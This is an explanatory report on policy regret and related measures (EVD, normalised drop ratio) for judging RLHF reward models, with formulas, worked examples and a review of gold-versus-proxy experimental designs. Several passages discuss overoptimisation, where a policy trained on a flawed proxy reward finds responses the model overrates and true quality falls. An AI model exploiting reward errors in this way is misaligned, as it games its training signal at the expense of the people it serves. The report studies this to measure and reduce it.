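# Policy regret as a measure of reward model quality

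## What policy regret measures and why it is needed

Policy regret is the true reward lost when a system is trained on an imperfect reward model instead of on correct scores. A reward model, usually built from a language model, scores responses to prompts. Developers train a second language model to write responses that score well. Where the scores are wrong, the second model can learn to write worse responses than it would have with correct scores. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour through rewards, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the second language model, and its action is the response it writes.

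Reward models matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for training a language model to give answers people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model with the reward model's scores. The gains can be large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that human labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

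### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Annotators therefore look at a prompt with two responses and pick one. To turn the picks into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

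$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training raises the scores of responses that annotators chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected, so that the formula gives as much probability as possible to the annotators' choices.

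The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a raw score such as 4.2 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models cannot be compared.

The learned reward model is an estimate of human preference and is likely to contain errors. Annotators supply a limited number of comparisons, and their choices are noisy. Giving each response a single hidden strength also simplifies how people choose. One familiar symptom is length bias, the tendency of RLHF to favour longer answers. Researchers call the learned model a proxy reward model because it stands in for a true reward that nobody has. Rewards that don't rely on human feedback can also be proxies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this is true of a reward for computer code that passes its unit tests,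 because the tests are never complete.

### Optimising a policy against the reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. This method samples n responses to a prompt from the initial policy (the language model before any optimisation against a reward), scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n equal to 1, this is the same as sampling from the initial policy. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

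Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself over many rounds. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction and lowers the probability of the others. It is called "proximal" because it discourages any one update from moving the policy far from its most recent version. Two newer algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, work the same way but replace the value function with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt.

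Both best-of-n and PPO move the policy away from its starting point, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the optimised policy produces, we can divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the initial policy gave that answer with probability one in eight, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. For best-of-n the formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In PPO runs, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

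Searching for responses with high scores finds ones the reward model overrates as well as good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a toy case in which the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true reward, and the other point comes from noise.

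In that toy case, more optimisation still helps, but by less than the proxy score suggests. Real reward models can behave worse. In their experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues found that the true score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which they call overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still starts from the observation that true performance can level off or decline beyond a certain KL divergence.

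### The two usual ways to judge a reward model

Developers can test a reward model's scores directly, or they can train a policy on it and look at the policy.

The direct test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in a fixed set where the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random scores would get half of all two-way comparisons right. Benchmarks such as RewardBench, which Lambert describes as the first for reward models, use similar tests. Shang and colleagues write that a main reason for the metric's popularity is that it requires only preference labels, not the true reward. It also takes little compute, since the reward model only has to score stored responses.

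However, the test involves no policy and counts every mistake equally. In training, some mistakes matter a great deal and others hardly at all. Shang and colleagues show this mathematically for a simplified kind of policy. A response's influence on each update is proportional to its probability, so a wrong score for a response that the initial policy almost never produces barely changes the course of training.

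They also prove that an error can help. Suppose the initial policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one. With correct scores, the mediocre answer still beats the average, so training first shifts probability towards it, and the policy may keep favouring it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay. Both the harmless error and the helpful one lower ranking accuracy.

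Reward models that score about the same on benchmarks can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which are language models that judge responses by writing out an assessment. They performed about equally well on three reward model benchmarks, and each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. However, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. One pair of models cannot show how often this happens, and how well accuracy predicts the outcome in general depends on how one builds the test set.

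The alternative is to judge the finished policy, through human ratings or benchmarks of its abilities. This is appealing because the policy is what people will use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model, and recommends using both kinds of evaluation.

But if the policy turns out badly, the reward model may have been wrong, or it may have been fine and the training may have failed to make use of it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls blaming the reward in the second case a false negative. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes the same ambiguity. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes further complications. Training a policy is expensive and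 noisy, and the result may change with the algorithm, the network architecture or the amount of computation. Human approval is also used both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy, so raters who fall for a confident wrong answer when they label the data will probably fall for it again when they judge the policy.

A policy can also perform well even though the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so evaluating the policy doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

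### A counterfactual question

Policy regret separates the effect of a bad reward from that of bad optimisation by adding a control run, in which the policy is trained on the true reward with everything else unchanged. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) defines it for RLHF as the performance gap between a policy optimised for the proxy and one optimised for the true reward. The paper adapts the idea from earlier theoretical work on reinforcement learning, and Gleave and colleagues had already used the term in much the same sense.

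"Policy regret" has an older and different meaning in online learning. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses it for the extra loss a player suffers compared with the best alternative sequence of moves, given that an adversary would have reacted differently to those moves. The term is still used this way, for instance in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), but that meaning involves no reward model, and this report never uses the term in that sense.

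An invented example shows what the control run adds. Suppose the initial policy earns an average true reward of 2.0, and training on a proxy reward model raises this to 3.0. The score of 3.0 alone doesn't show whether the reward model is poor. To find out, the developer trains a second copy of the initial policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and settings. If this copy reaches 6.0, the regret is 3.0. Training on the proxy achieved only a quarter of the possible gain of 4.0, so the reward model is the bottleneck. If the copy reaches only 3.2, the regret is 0.2. Training on perfect scores would have helped only slightly more, so the developer should look at the training procedure before collecting more preference data.

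The two cases have the same finished policy but different comparators. The comparator is the policy against which regret measures the shortfall. Choosing the comparator and the scale is a large part of defining regret properly.

The example also shows that regret depends on the strength of optimisation and the environment as well as the reward model. A reward model with a regret of 0.2 under weak optimisation may have a higher regret under strong optimisation, where the policy has more opportunity to find the model's errors. In the example of the three states, the faulty reward has zero regret while A is reachable and a large regret when it is not. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same, so the regret is zero for every reward function. The control run therefore addresses the false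 negatives of policy evaluation but not the false positives, where a faulty reward function has low regret.

Regret can also be negative when the comparator is an actual training run. Shang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, some reward model errors make true reward rise faster. When that happens, a policy trained on the proxy can for a time earn more true reward than one trained on the true reward itself.

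Measuring policy regret requires a true reward to train on. Human preferences are not available as a function that a computer can call for each response during training, so Wen and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, use another reward model, the gold reward model, as the true reward. Even then, each measurement of regret requires two optimised policies, so Wen and colleagues treat regret as the quantity that tests needing less compute, such as ranking accuracy, should predict.

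## Choosing the comparator and the scale

Every version of policy regret measures the difference in true reward between two policies. The versions differ in which policies they compare and what they divide the difference by, and these choices can change which of two reward models ranks higher. In the formulas below, $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward that policy $\pi$ earns.

### Regret in inverse reinforcement learning

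Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, for example from recordings of drivers merging onto a motorway. To test an algorithm, researchers usually specify a true reward, generate expert behaviour from it, and check what reward the algorithm recovers.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) discusses comparing the learned and true reward functions number by number. This can mislead, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy, and two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the situations in which the resulting policies act alike doesn't work well either, because a single wrong action at a crucial moment can ruin the task.

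Arora and Doshi conclude that one should compare what the policies are worth. Their inverse learning error is

$$\text{ILE} = \lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat{\pi}_E} \rVert_p$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\hat{\pi}_E$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. $V^{\pi}$ lists the expected total reward from following $\pi$ from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Both policies' values are computed with the true reward, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ condenses their differences into one number. The error is zero when the policies are identical or both optimal under the true reward. Arora and Doshi note that the formula is useful only for tests in which the researcher knows the true reward.

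A close relative is the expected value difference (EVD), which compares two averages instead of two lists. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, define it as

$$\text{EVD} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy derived from the learned reward. No policy earns more than the optimal one, so EVD is never negative. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, write the same difference with absolute value bars. Their algorithm produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, so they compute EVD for reward functions drawn from that distribution.

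EVD ignores errors that don't affect behaviour. In one of Mandyam and colleagues' tests, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid where only the upper right corner has a reward. The learned reward was wrong in several other squares, but an agent following it would still have headed for that corner.

EVD can change with the environment, as in the earlier three-state example. Jin and colleagues tested this with a grid of red and blue squares, where the reward for a square depends on how many of the nine squares in its neighbourhood are blue. Their own method and an older one both did well on the grid that supplied the demonstrations. On a new grid with the same rule, their method had a much lower EVD than the older one. This test works only because computing EVD involves re-optimising, which means finding the best policy for the learned reward on the new grid.

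Many algorithms also output a policy while they learn the reward, and a researcher can score that policy instead. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, call the result stochastic EVD. The comparator is still the optimal policy for the true reward. They write that a low EVD may indicate a good learned reward, while a low stochastic EVD may indicate a good output policy.

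EVD and stochastic EVD can give different results because some algorithms save computation by only approximating the best policy for the reward they are learning. Sanghvi and colleagues found that two such algorithms did badly with few demonstrations in a grid with obstacles. They list stochastic EVD, but not EVD, among the measures that showed this.

Policy regret in RLHF is closer to stochastic expected value difference (EVD). Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a reward model that scores free text, so researchers evaluate whatever policy a limited amount of training produces. That policy's shortfall from the true optimum therefore reflects both errors in the reward model and the limits of training.

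### Rescaling by the best and worst policies

EVD comes in units of reward, so a value of 2 may be trivial on one task and disastrous on another. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by rescaling rewards so that the worst possible policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a task in which each action earns a reward and influences which state comes next. On their scale, a policy's shortfall from the optimum is

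$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

This normalised regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst one.

An optimal comparator is convenient for theory, since one can sometimes bound the regret without training a control policy. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is then the product of this vector and a vector of rewards. Suppose the true and proxy reward vectors both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$. If a certain idealised algorithm optimises the proxy, the unscaled shortfall $\max J - J(\pi)$ is at most

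$$D - d\cos\theta$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two policies' vectors and $d$ is how far training has moved the policy. Roughly, $D$ limits how much there is to gain, and $d\cos\theta$ is what training has gained already. The bound is hard to compute exactly, and at an angle of 90 degrees the second term vanishes, so further training on the proxy guarantees nothing.

The quantity that Karwowski and colleagues track in their experiments has a different comparator. Their normalised drop height is the true reward at the end of training minus the highest true reward at any point along the way, so it compares a policy with an earlier version of itself. A policy that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 on the rescaled axis has a drop height of 0 and a normalised regret of 0.6. (By the paper's definition a drop is a negative number, although the paper later counts drops as values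 above zero.)

A method can have a drop height of zero and still lose a lot of reward. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, and devised a rule that stops training early enough to prevent every drop. But stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

### A KL budget for language models

The best and worst policies are poor reference points for a language model. The best policy would always write the text with the highest true reward of all possible texts. No ordinary training run comes close to this, so every proxy would appear to have a large regret, most of it due to the limits of training.

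Wen and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to policies that are no further from the initial policy $\pi_0$ than the one under test. If the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ is $\lambda$, the regret of $\pi$ is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\text{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_0) \le \lambda} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\text{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_0) \le \lambda} J(\pi') - \min_{\text{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_0) \le \lambda} J(\pi')}$$

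The paper uses a strict inequality, but allowing equality includes $\pi$ itself among the candidates. The value is 0 if no policy within the budget $\lambda$ earns more than $\pi$, and 1 if none earns less. A policy that has barely moved is compared only with others that have barely moved.

Wen and colleagues give two reasons why they can't compute this. The first is that they can't compute the optimal policy. Its general form is known. Each response's probability is its probability under the initial policy, multiplied by an exponential function of the true reward and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. They can't compute the worst policy in the budget for the same reason.

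The other reason is that KL divergence is hard to control. Wen and colleagues run PPO with no KL penalty, so nothing keeps a run at a chosen distance from the initial policy. Each proxy-trained policy ends up at a different distance, so each would need its own best and worst policies for comparison.

### The normalised drop ratio

Wen and colleagues replace the formula with one that requires only three policies, all of which they can produce. They call it the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

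$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

The policy $\pi$ is $\pi_0$ after training on the proxy reward model, and $\pi^*$ now stands for $\pi_0$ after training on the gold reward model with identical settings. NDR is the gain from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the gold reward model. It is not a version of drop height, despite the similar name.

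The comparator is now a trained policy instead of an optimum. If PPO tends to miss good responses, it will probably miss them in both runs, so those misses won't raise the regret attributed to the proxy.

The denominator also changes, from the gap between the worst and best policies in the KL-budget formula to the gap between the initial and gold-trained policies in NDR. Regret within a KL budget always lies between 0 and 1, but NDR is unbounded. If training on the gold reward model hardly helps, the denominator is close to zero, and a small difference between the two trained policies produces a very large ratio.

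NDR does not require the two trained policies to be equally far from the initial policy. With best-of-n this makes little difference, because the KL divergence depends almost entirely on n, and n is the same for both. With PPO, the same settings can move one policy much further than the other.

Adding a constant to all gold scores doesn't change the regret, because the constant cancels in the subtractions. Multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels in the division. Wen and colleagues need this property because they use several reward models in turn as the gold model, and each has its own scale.

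To see what the values mean, take the invented example from earlier, where the initial policy earns 2.0 and the gold-trained policy earns 6.0. If the proxy-trained policy also reaches 6.0, NDR is 1 and the proxy's errors have cost nothing. At 4.0, NDR is 0.5, so training on the proxy achieved half of the possible gain. At 2.0, NDR is 0 and the training was useless. At 1.0, NDR is −0.25, which means that training on the proxy made the policy worse than it was at the start. At 7.0, NDR is 1.25, and the proxy was a better training signal than the gold reward model itself. Regret as a share of the possible gain is 1 minus NDR, or

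$$1 - \text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

From here on, "regret" without a qualifier means this quantity. It is 0 when the proxy does as well as the gold reward model, 1 when training on the proxy gains nothing, and negative when the proxy does better.

Two details in Wen and colleagues' paper can confuse readers about the direction of the scale. The sentence after the NDR formula swaps the two policies, making $\pi$ the gold-trained one and $\pi^*$ the proxy-trained one. Read literally, this inverts the ratio, so a proxy achieving a quarter of the possible gain would have an NDR of 4 instead of 0.25. The paper also reports that ranking accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", which sounds as if more accurate reward models produced worse policies.

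The second oddity arises because Wen and colleagues correlate accuracy with NDR, which goes up as regret goes down. Their Spearman correlations, which compare rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, are 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. With regret as 1 minus NDR, these become −0.753 and −0.610. The positive sign also shows that the swapped sentence is a mistake. If the ratio were inverted, better proxies would have lower values (as long as both gains are positive), and the correlation with accuracy should be negative.

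### A worked example

Suppose a language model can give only three responses to a prompt: a poor one, a decent one and an excellent one. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 4. The initial policy gives them with probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, so its average true reward is 1.

Proxy A scores the responses 0, 1 and 2. It gets the order right, but all its scores are half what they should be. Proxy B scores them 0, 3 and 2, so it wrongly puts the decent response above the excellent one.

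Training multiplies each response's initial probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the exact solution for one strength of KL penalty. For proxy B, the three products are 0.55, 0.40 × 8 = 3.20 and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. They add up to 3.95, so the decent response has a probability of 3.20/3.95, or 0.81, after training.

| Policy | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Average true reward | KL divergence |
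|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trained on true reward | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 2.17 | 0.42 |
| Trained on proxy A | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Trained on proxy B | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.38 |

For EVD, we ignore the trained policies and find the response with the highest reward under each proxy. The optimal policy for proxy A always gives the excellent response, so its EVD is 0. The optimal policy for proxy B always gives the decent response and earns 2 instead of 4, so its EVD is 2. With only one prompt, inverse learning error equals EVD. For stochastic EVD, we subtract each trained policy's average reward from 4. Since the best possible policy earns 4 and the worst earns 0, dividing by 4 puts the result on Karwowski and colleagues' scale.

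Regret within a KL budget compares the trained policy's true reward with the best and worst achievable within that budget. Proxy A's scores are exactly half the true rewards, so training on it gives the same policy as training on the true reward at half the strength. No policy within the same KL divergence of the initial policy earns more, so the regret is 0. The policy trained on proxy B earns 1.823, while the best policy within a KL divergence of 0.38 earns 2.109 and the worst earns 0.127. Its regret is (2.109 − 1.823)/(2.109 − 0.127), or 0.14.

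Training on the true reward gains 1.17, while training on proxy A gains 0.55 and on proxy B 0.82. The NDR is therefore 0.47 for proxy A and 0.70 for proxy B.

| Measure | Proxy A | Proxy B | Better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVD | 0 | 2.00 | A |
| Stochastic EVD | 2.45 | 2.18 | B |
| Stochastic EVD on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 | B |
| Regret within a KL budget | 0 | 0.14 | A |
| 1 − NDR | 0.53 | 0.30 | B |

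The KL-budget formula ranks proxy A as the better of the two proxies, but its replacement, NDR, ranks it as the worse. The order flips because NDR compares policies at different distances from the initial policy. Proxy A moved the policy in exactly the right direction but not very far, and NDR counts the short distance as regret. The new denominator isn't the cause, because if we keep the KL budget but measure gains from the initial policy, the regrets are 0 for proxy A and 0.26 for the other proxy, so proxy A still ranks first.

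Whether this should count against proxy A depends on what the developer can change. If the training settings are fixed, proxy B produces the better policy. If the developer can double the strength of training, proxy A produces the same policy as the true reward would have, and its regret falls to 0. Best-of-n avoids the issue because it uses only the order of the scores. With best-of-2, proxy A has a regret of 0 and proxy B 0.14.

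Proxies with compressed scores can arise in real experiments. Wen and colleagues create their proxies by randomly flipping some of the preference labels, and noisy labels make a reward model less confident. For instance, flipping a quarter of the labels cuts a 95% preference for the better response to about 73%, which shrinks the score gap between the two responses in a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model from three points to about one. PPO code that rescales rewards would remove some or all of this effect.

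### Optimal or trained comparator

The choice between an optimal and a trained comparator is easier to see if we split the shortfall from the optimum into two parts:

$$J_{\max} - J(\pi) = \big[J_{\max} - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big]$$

$J_{\max}$ is the reward of the best possible policy, $\pi^*$ is the gold-trained policy and $\pi$ is the proxy-trained one. The first bracket is the reward that training fails to achieve even with correct scores, and the second is the additional loss from using the proxy. In the worked example, proxy B's shortfall of 2.18 consists of 1.83 from the limits of training and 0.35 from the proxy. Proxy A's shortfall consists of the same 1.83 plus 0.62 from the proxy.

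The first bracket is the same for every proxy that goes through the same training, so stochastic EVD and 1 minus NDR always rank these proxies in the same order, provided that training on the true reward helps at all. Either measure is enough for picking the best reward model from a set. Their sizes mean different things, though. A stochastic EVD of 2.18 makes proxy B look like a bad reward model, but most of that loss would have occurred even with training on the true reward.

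The trained comparator suits the question that policy regret is meant to answer because it isolates the second bracket. Its weakness is that it changes with the training settings. An optimal policy depends only on the task and the true reward, whereas the quality of a gold-trained policy may vary widely between laboratories. Two studies could both report a regret of 0.3 even though training on the gold reward model gained ten times as much in one as in the other. Readers can see this difference if a study reports the gold reward of all three policies and not just their ratio.

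## Building a stand-in for the true reward

Researchers usually create proxies that differ from a gold reward model by imitating RLHF, with the gold model in place of the human annotators. The experimenter picks a gold reward model, collects pairs of responses, uses the gold scores to label the better response in each pair, and trains other reward models, the proxies, on those labels. How the proxies err depends on the experimenter's choices at each step.

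### The original design

The procedure goes back to Gao and colleagues, who adopted it because human labels cost too much. The effects they wanted to measure were so small that estimating them from human choices would have taken a very large number of comparisons. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

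To make each training comparison, Gao and colleagues had the initial policy write two responses to the same prompt, and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them to test the proxies. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out of the published trends because their accuracy was close to chance and their results did not fit.

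When both responses come from the initial policy, the proxy learns about the kind of text that optimisation starts from. The alternative is to relabel an existing preference dataset, which avoids having to generate responses. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) relabels two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. It uses half of each dataset to train reward models and the other half to optimise the policy, so the policy doesn't train on prompts the proxy has already seen.

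### Recentring and rescaling the scores

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the initial policy average 0 and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. For example, if the initial policy averages 3 on the gold model with a standard deviation of 2, a response with a raw gold score of 7 gets an adjusted score of 2.

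The third adjustment corrects overconfidence caused by the labels. Because the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as preferred, a proxy that already ranks every training pair correctly can still improve its fit by doubling all its scores. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that brought its preference probabilities closest to the gold model's on a validation set.

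Shifting or rescaling the gold scores after the experiment doesn't change NDR, as the previous section explained, but it helps when plotting proxy and gold scores on one graph or comparing gains across experiments. Aouad and colleagues similarly measure every gain from the average at n = 1, which is the initial policy, and divide it by a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores.

Rescaling the reward during training, however, can change the policy. It makes no difference to best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues expected little effect on their PPO runs, since they used no KL penalty and their optimiser, Adam, compensates for a constant factor in the reward. But the scale matters when there is a KL penalty, as with proxy A in the worked example. Shang and colleagues train with a KL penalty and normalise the rewards in every batch, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.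 If rewards were normalised this way in both the gold run and the proxy run, proxy A would produce the same policy as the true reward, so its regret would be zero.

### Deterministic and noisy labels

Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier, so they went back to deterministic labels. With deterministic labels, the proxy's errors can't come from wrong labels, only from limits such as its size or the amount of data. But these labels record only the order of two responses, so a gold lead of 0.01 and a gold lead of 5 produce the same label.

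Random labels usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gold scores as the hidden strengths. Over many comparisons, the proxy can learn from the share of wins both which response is better and by how much. Labeling mistakes also occur mainly on pairs with close scores, where human annotators presumably disagree most.

Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels in this way, and 33.6% of them differed from the deterministic ones. The same share would result if every pair were about 0.7 points apart. The amount of noise depends on the scale of the gold scores, which is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the scores by ten would turn a gap of 0.7 into a gap of 7, and the worse response would then win only about once in a thousand comparisons. Two experiments that both use "Bradley-Terry labels" can therefore have very different amounts of noise.

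Noisy test labels also limit the accuracy a proxy can reach. Even the gold model would match only 66.4% of Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization*, which also draws its labels at random, reports proxy accuracies of 0.69 on dialogues and 0.76 on summaries. How much of the remaining error comes from the proxies depends on how noisy the validation labels were.

A simpler way to add noise is to flip a fixed share of the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models and data, and trained its proxies with 25% label noise. *InfoRM* (2024) mislabeled the same share to imitate annotators who often disagree, but also kept a clean version of the dataset, so the effect of the noise is visible. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*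 (2025) added 15% noise as a robustness check, and the noise lowered the gold scores of all the training methods compared. A fixed share is easy to control and report, but it is less realistic than Bradley-Terry noise because random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

### Rotating the gold model

Wen and colleagues use each of ten reward models as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as its proxies. This gives 90 gold-proxy pairs, whereas a single fixed gold model would give only nine. They need to train only ten policies, one per reward model, because each policy counts as the gold-trained policy when its reward model is gold and as a proxy-trained policy otherwise.

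All ten reward models start from Llama-3-instruct-8B, which is also the initial policy. Wen and colleagues merged eight public preference datasets, some labelled by humans and some by GPT-4, and filtered them down to 112,400 comparisons. They set aside 7,052 of these for validation, then flipped a different share of the training labels for each model.

The flips overlap by design, so a training set with 10% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped disagree on exactly 5% of the labels. With independent flips, they would have disagreed on 22%. Because of the overlap, the difference between two flip rates equals the share of labels on which the two sets disagree, and the experiment covers pairs ranging from nearly identical to very different.

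Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model here never labels anything. The gold and proxy models both learn from the same outside judgements, but with different fractions of the labels flipped. If all ten flip rates differ, the proxy was trained on cleaner labels than the gold model in half of the 90 pairs. Regret can still be computed, because it only requires treating some reward as the truth, but in those pairs the proxy's "errors" include cases where it is closer than the gold model to the original judgements.

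The larger problem is that the 90 pairs are not independent. Each reward model appears in 18 of them, nine times as gold and nine times as proxy, so one bad PPO run distorts a fifth of the data. It lowers the nine NDR values in which the resulting policy is the proxy-trained one. If the gains are positive, it also raises the nine in which that policy is the gold-trained one, because its small gain is the denominator. The ranking accuracies are even less independent. Model A's accuracy judged by model B equals model B's accuracy judged by model A, so the 90 pairs contain only 45 distinct accuracies.

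Treating the pairs as independent would make the results look much more certain than they are. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.61 from 90 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.73. From ten independent observations, the interval would be −0.03 to 0.90. The correct width for this design is probably between those two, and resampling whole reward models instead of pairs would give an estimate. The margins of error in Wen and colleagues' tables don't address this problem because they come from redrawing the test data 64 times while keeping the same ten reward models and policies.

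Wen and colleagues also tried two variants without flipped labels, both with best-of-n only. In one, the reward models are Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the other, they split the training data at random into ten parts and trained the first model on one part, the second on two parts, and so on. The training sets again overlap heavily, since the ninth model's data makes up nine tenths of the tenth model's.

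### Ready-made and much larger gold models

Shang and colleagues use public reward models instead of training their own. Their gold model is ArmoRM, and their proxies are 13 other models, chosen to cover a wide range of scores on the benchmark RewardBench2 (from 30.6 to 84.1). They relabel about 10,000 comparisons with the gold model, drop those in which both responses have the same gold score, and measure the proxies' accuracy on examples from the rest.

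The main advantage of this approach is that these proxies have the kinds of flaws that real reward models have. But the 13 models differ in size, base model and training data all at once, so if one does badly, it is hard to tell why. Shang and colleagues also never use the gold model in training. They can therefore rank the proxies by how much each raises the gold score, but to compute policy regret they would need one more run, with ArmoRM as the reward.

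Aouad and colleagues return to the original design with newer models and a gold model much larger than its proxies. The gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt with no response used twice.

| Experiment | Gold model | Proxies | Source of the proxies' labels | How the proxies differ from gold |
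|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 family | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 family | Gold model, deterministic | Smaller size, limited data |
| Wen and colleagues, main design | Each of ten 8B Llama models in turn | The other nine | Public datasets, partly flipped | Share of flipped labels |
| Shang and colleagues | ArmoRM | 13 public models | Chosen by each model's developers | Different origin |
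| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama family | 0.6B to 4B, Qwen family | Gold model, deterministic or random | Smaller size, limited data, different base model |

### What kind of error each recipe creates

Random label flips don't depend on the content of the responses, so correct labels on similar pairs offset the wrong ones. With enough data, and fewer than half the labels flipped, a proxy can still learn the right order, though its scores will be closer together. In practice, flipping labels has much the same effect as removing data. A label with a 25% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.19 bits, compared with up to one bit for a reliable label, so 100,000 such noisy labels carry about as much information as 19,000 reliable ones.

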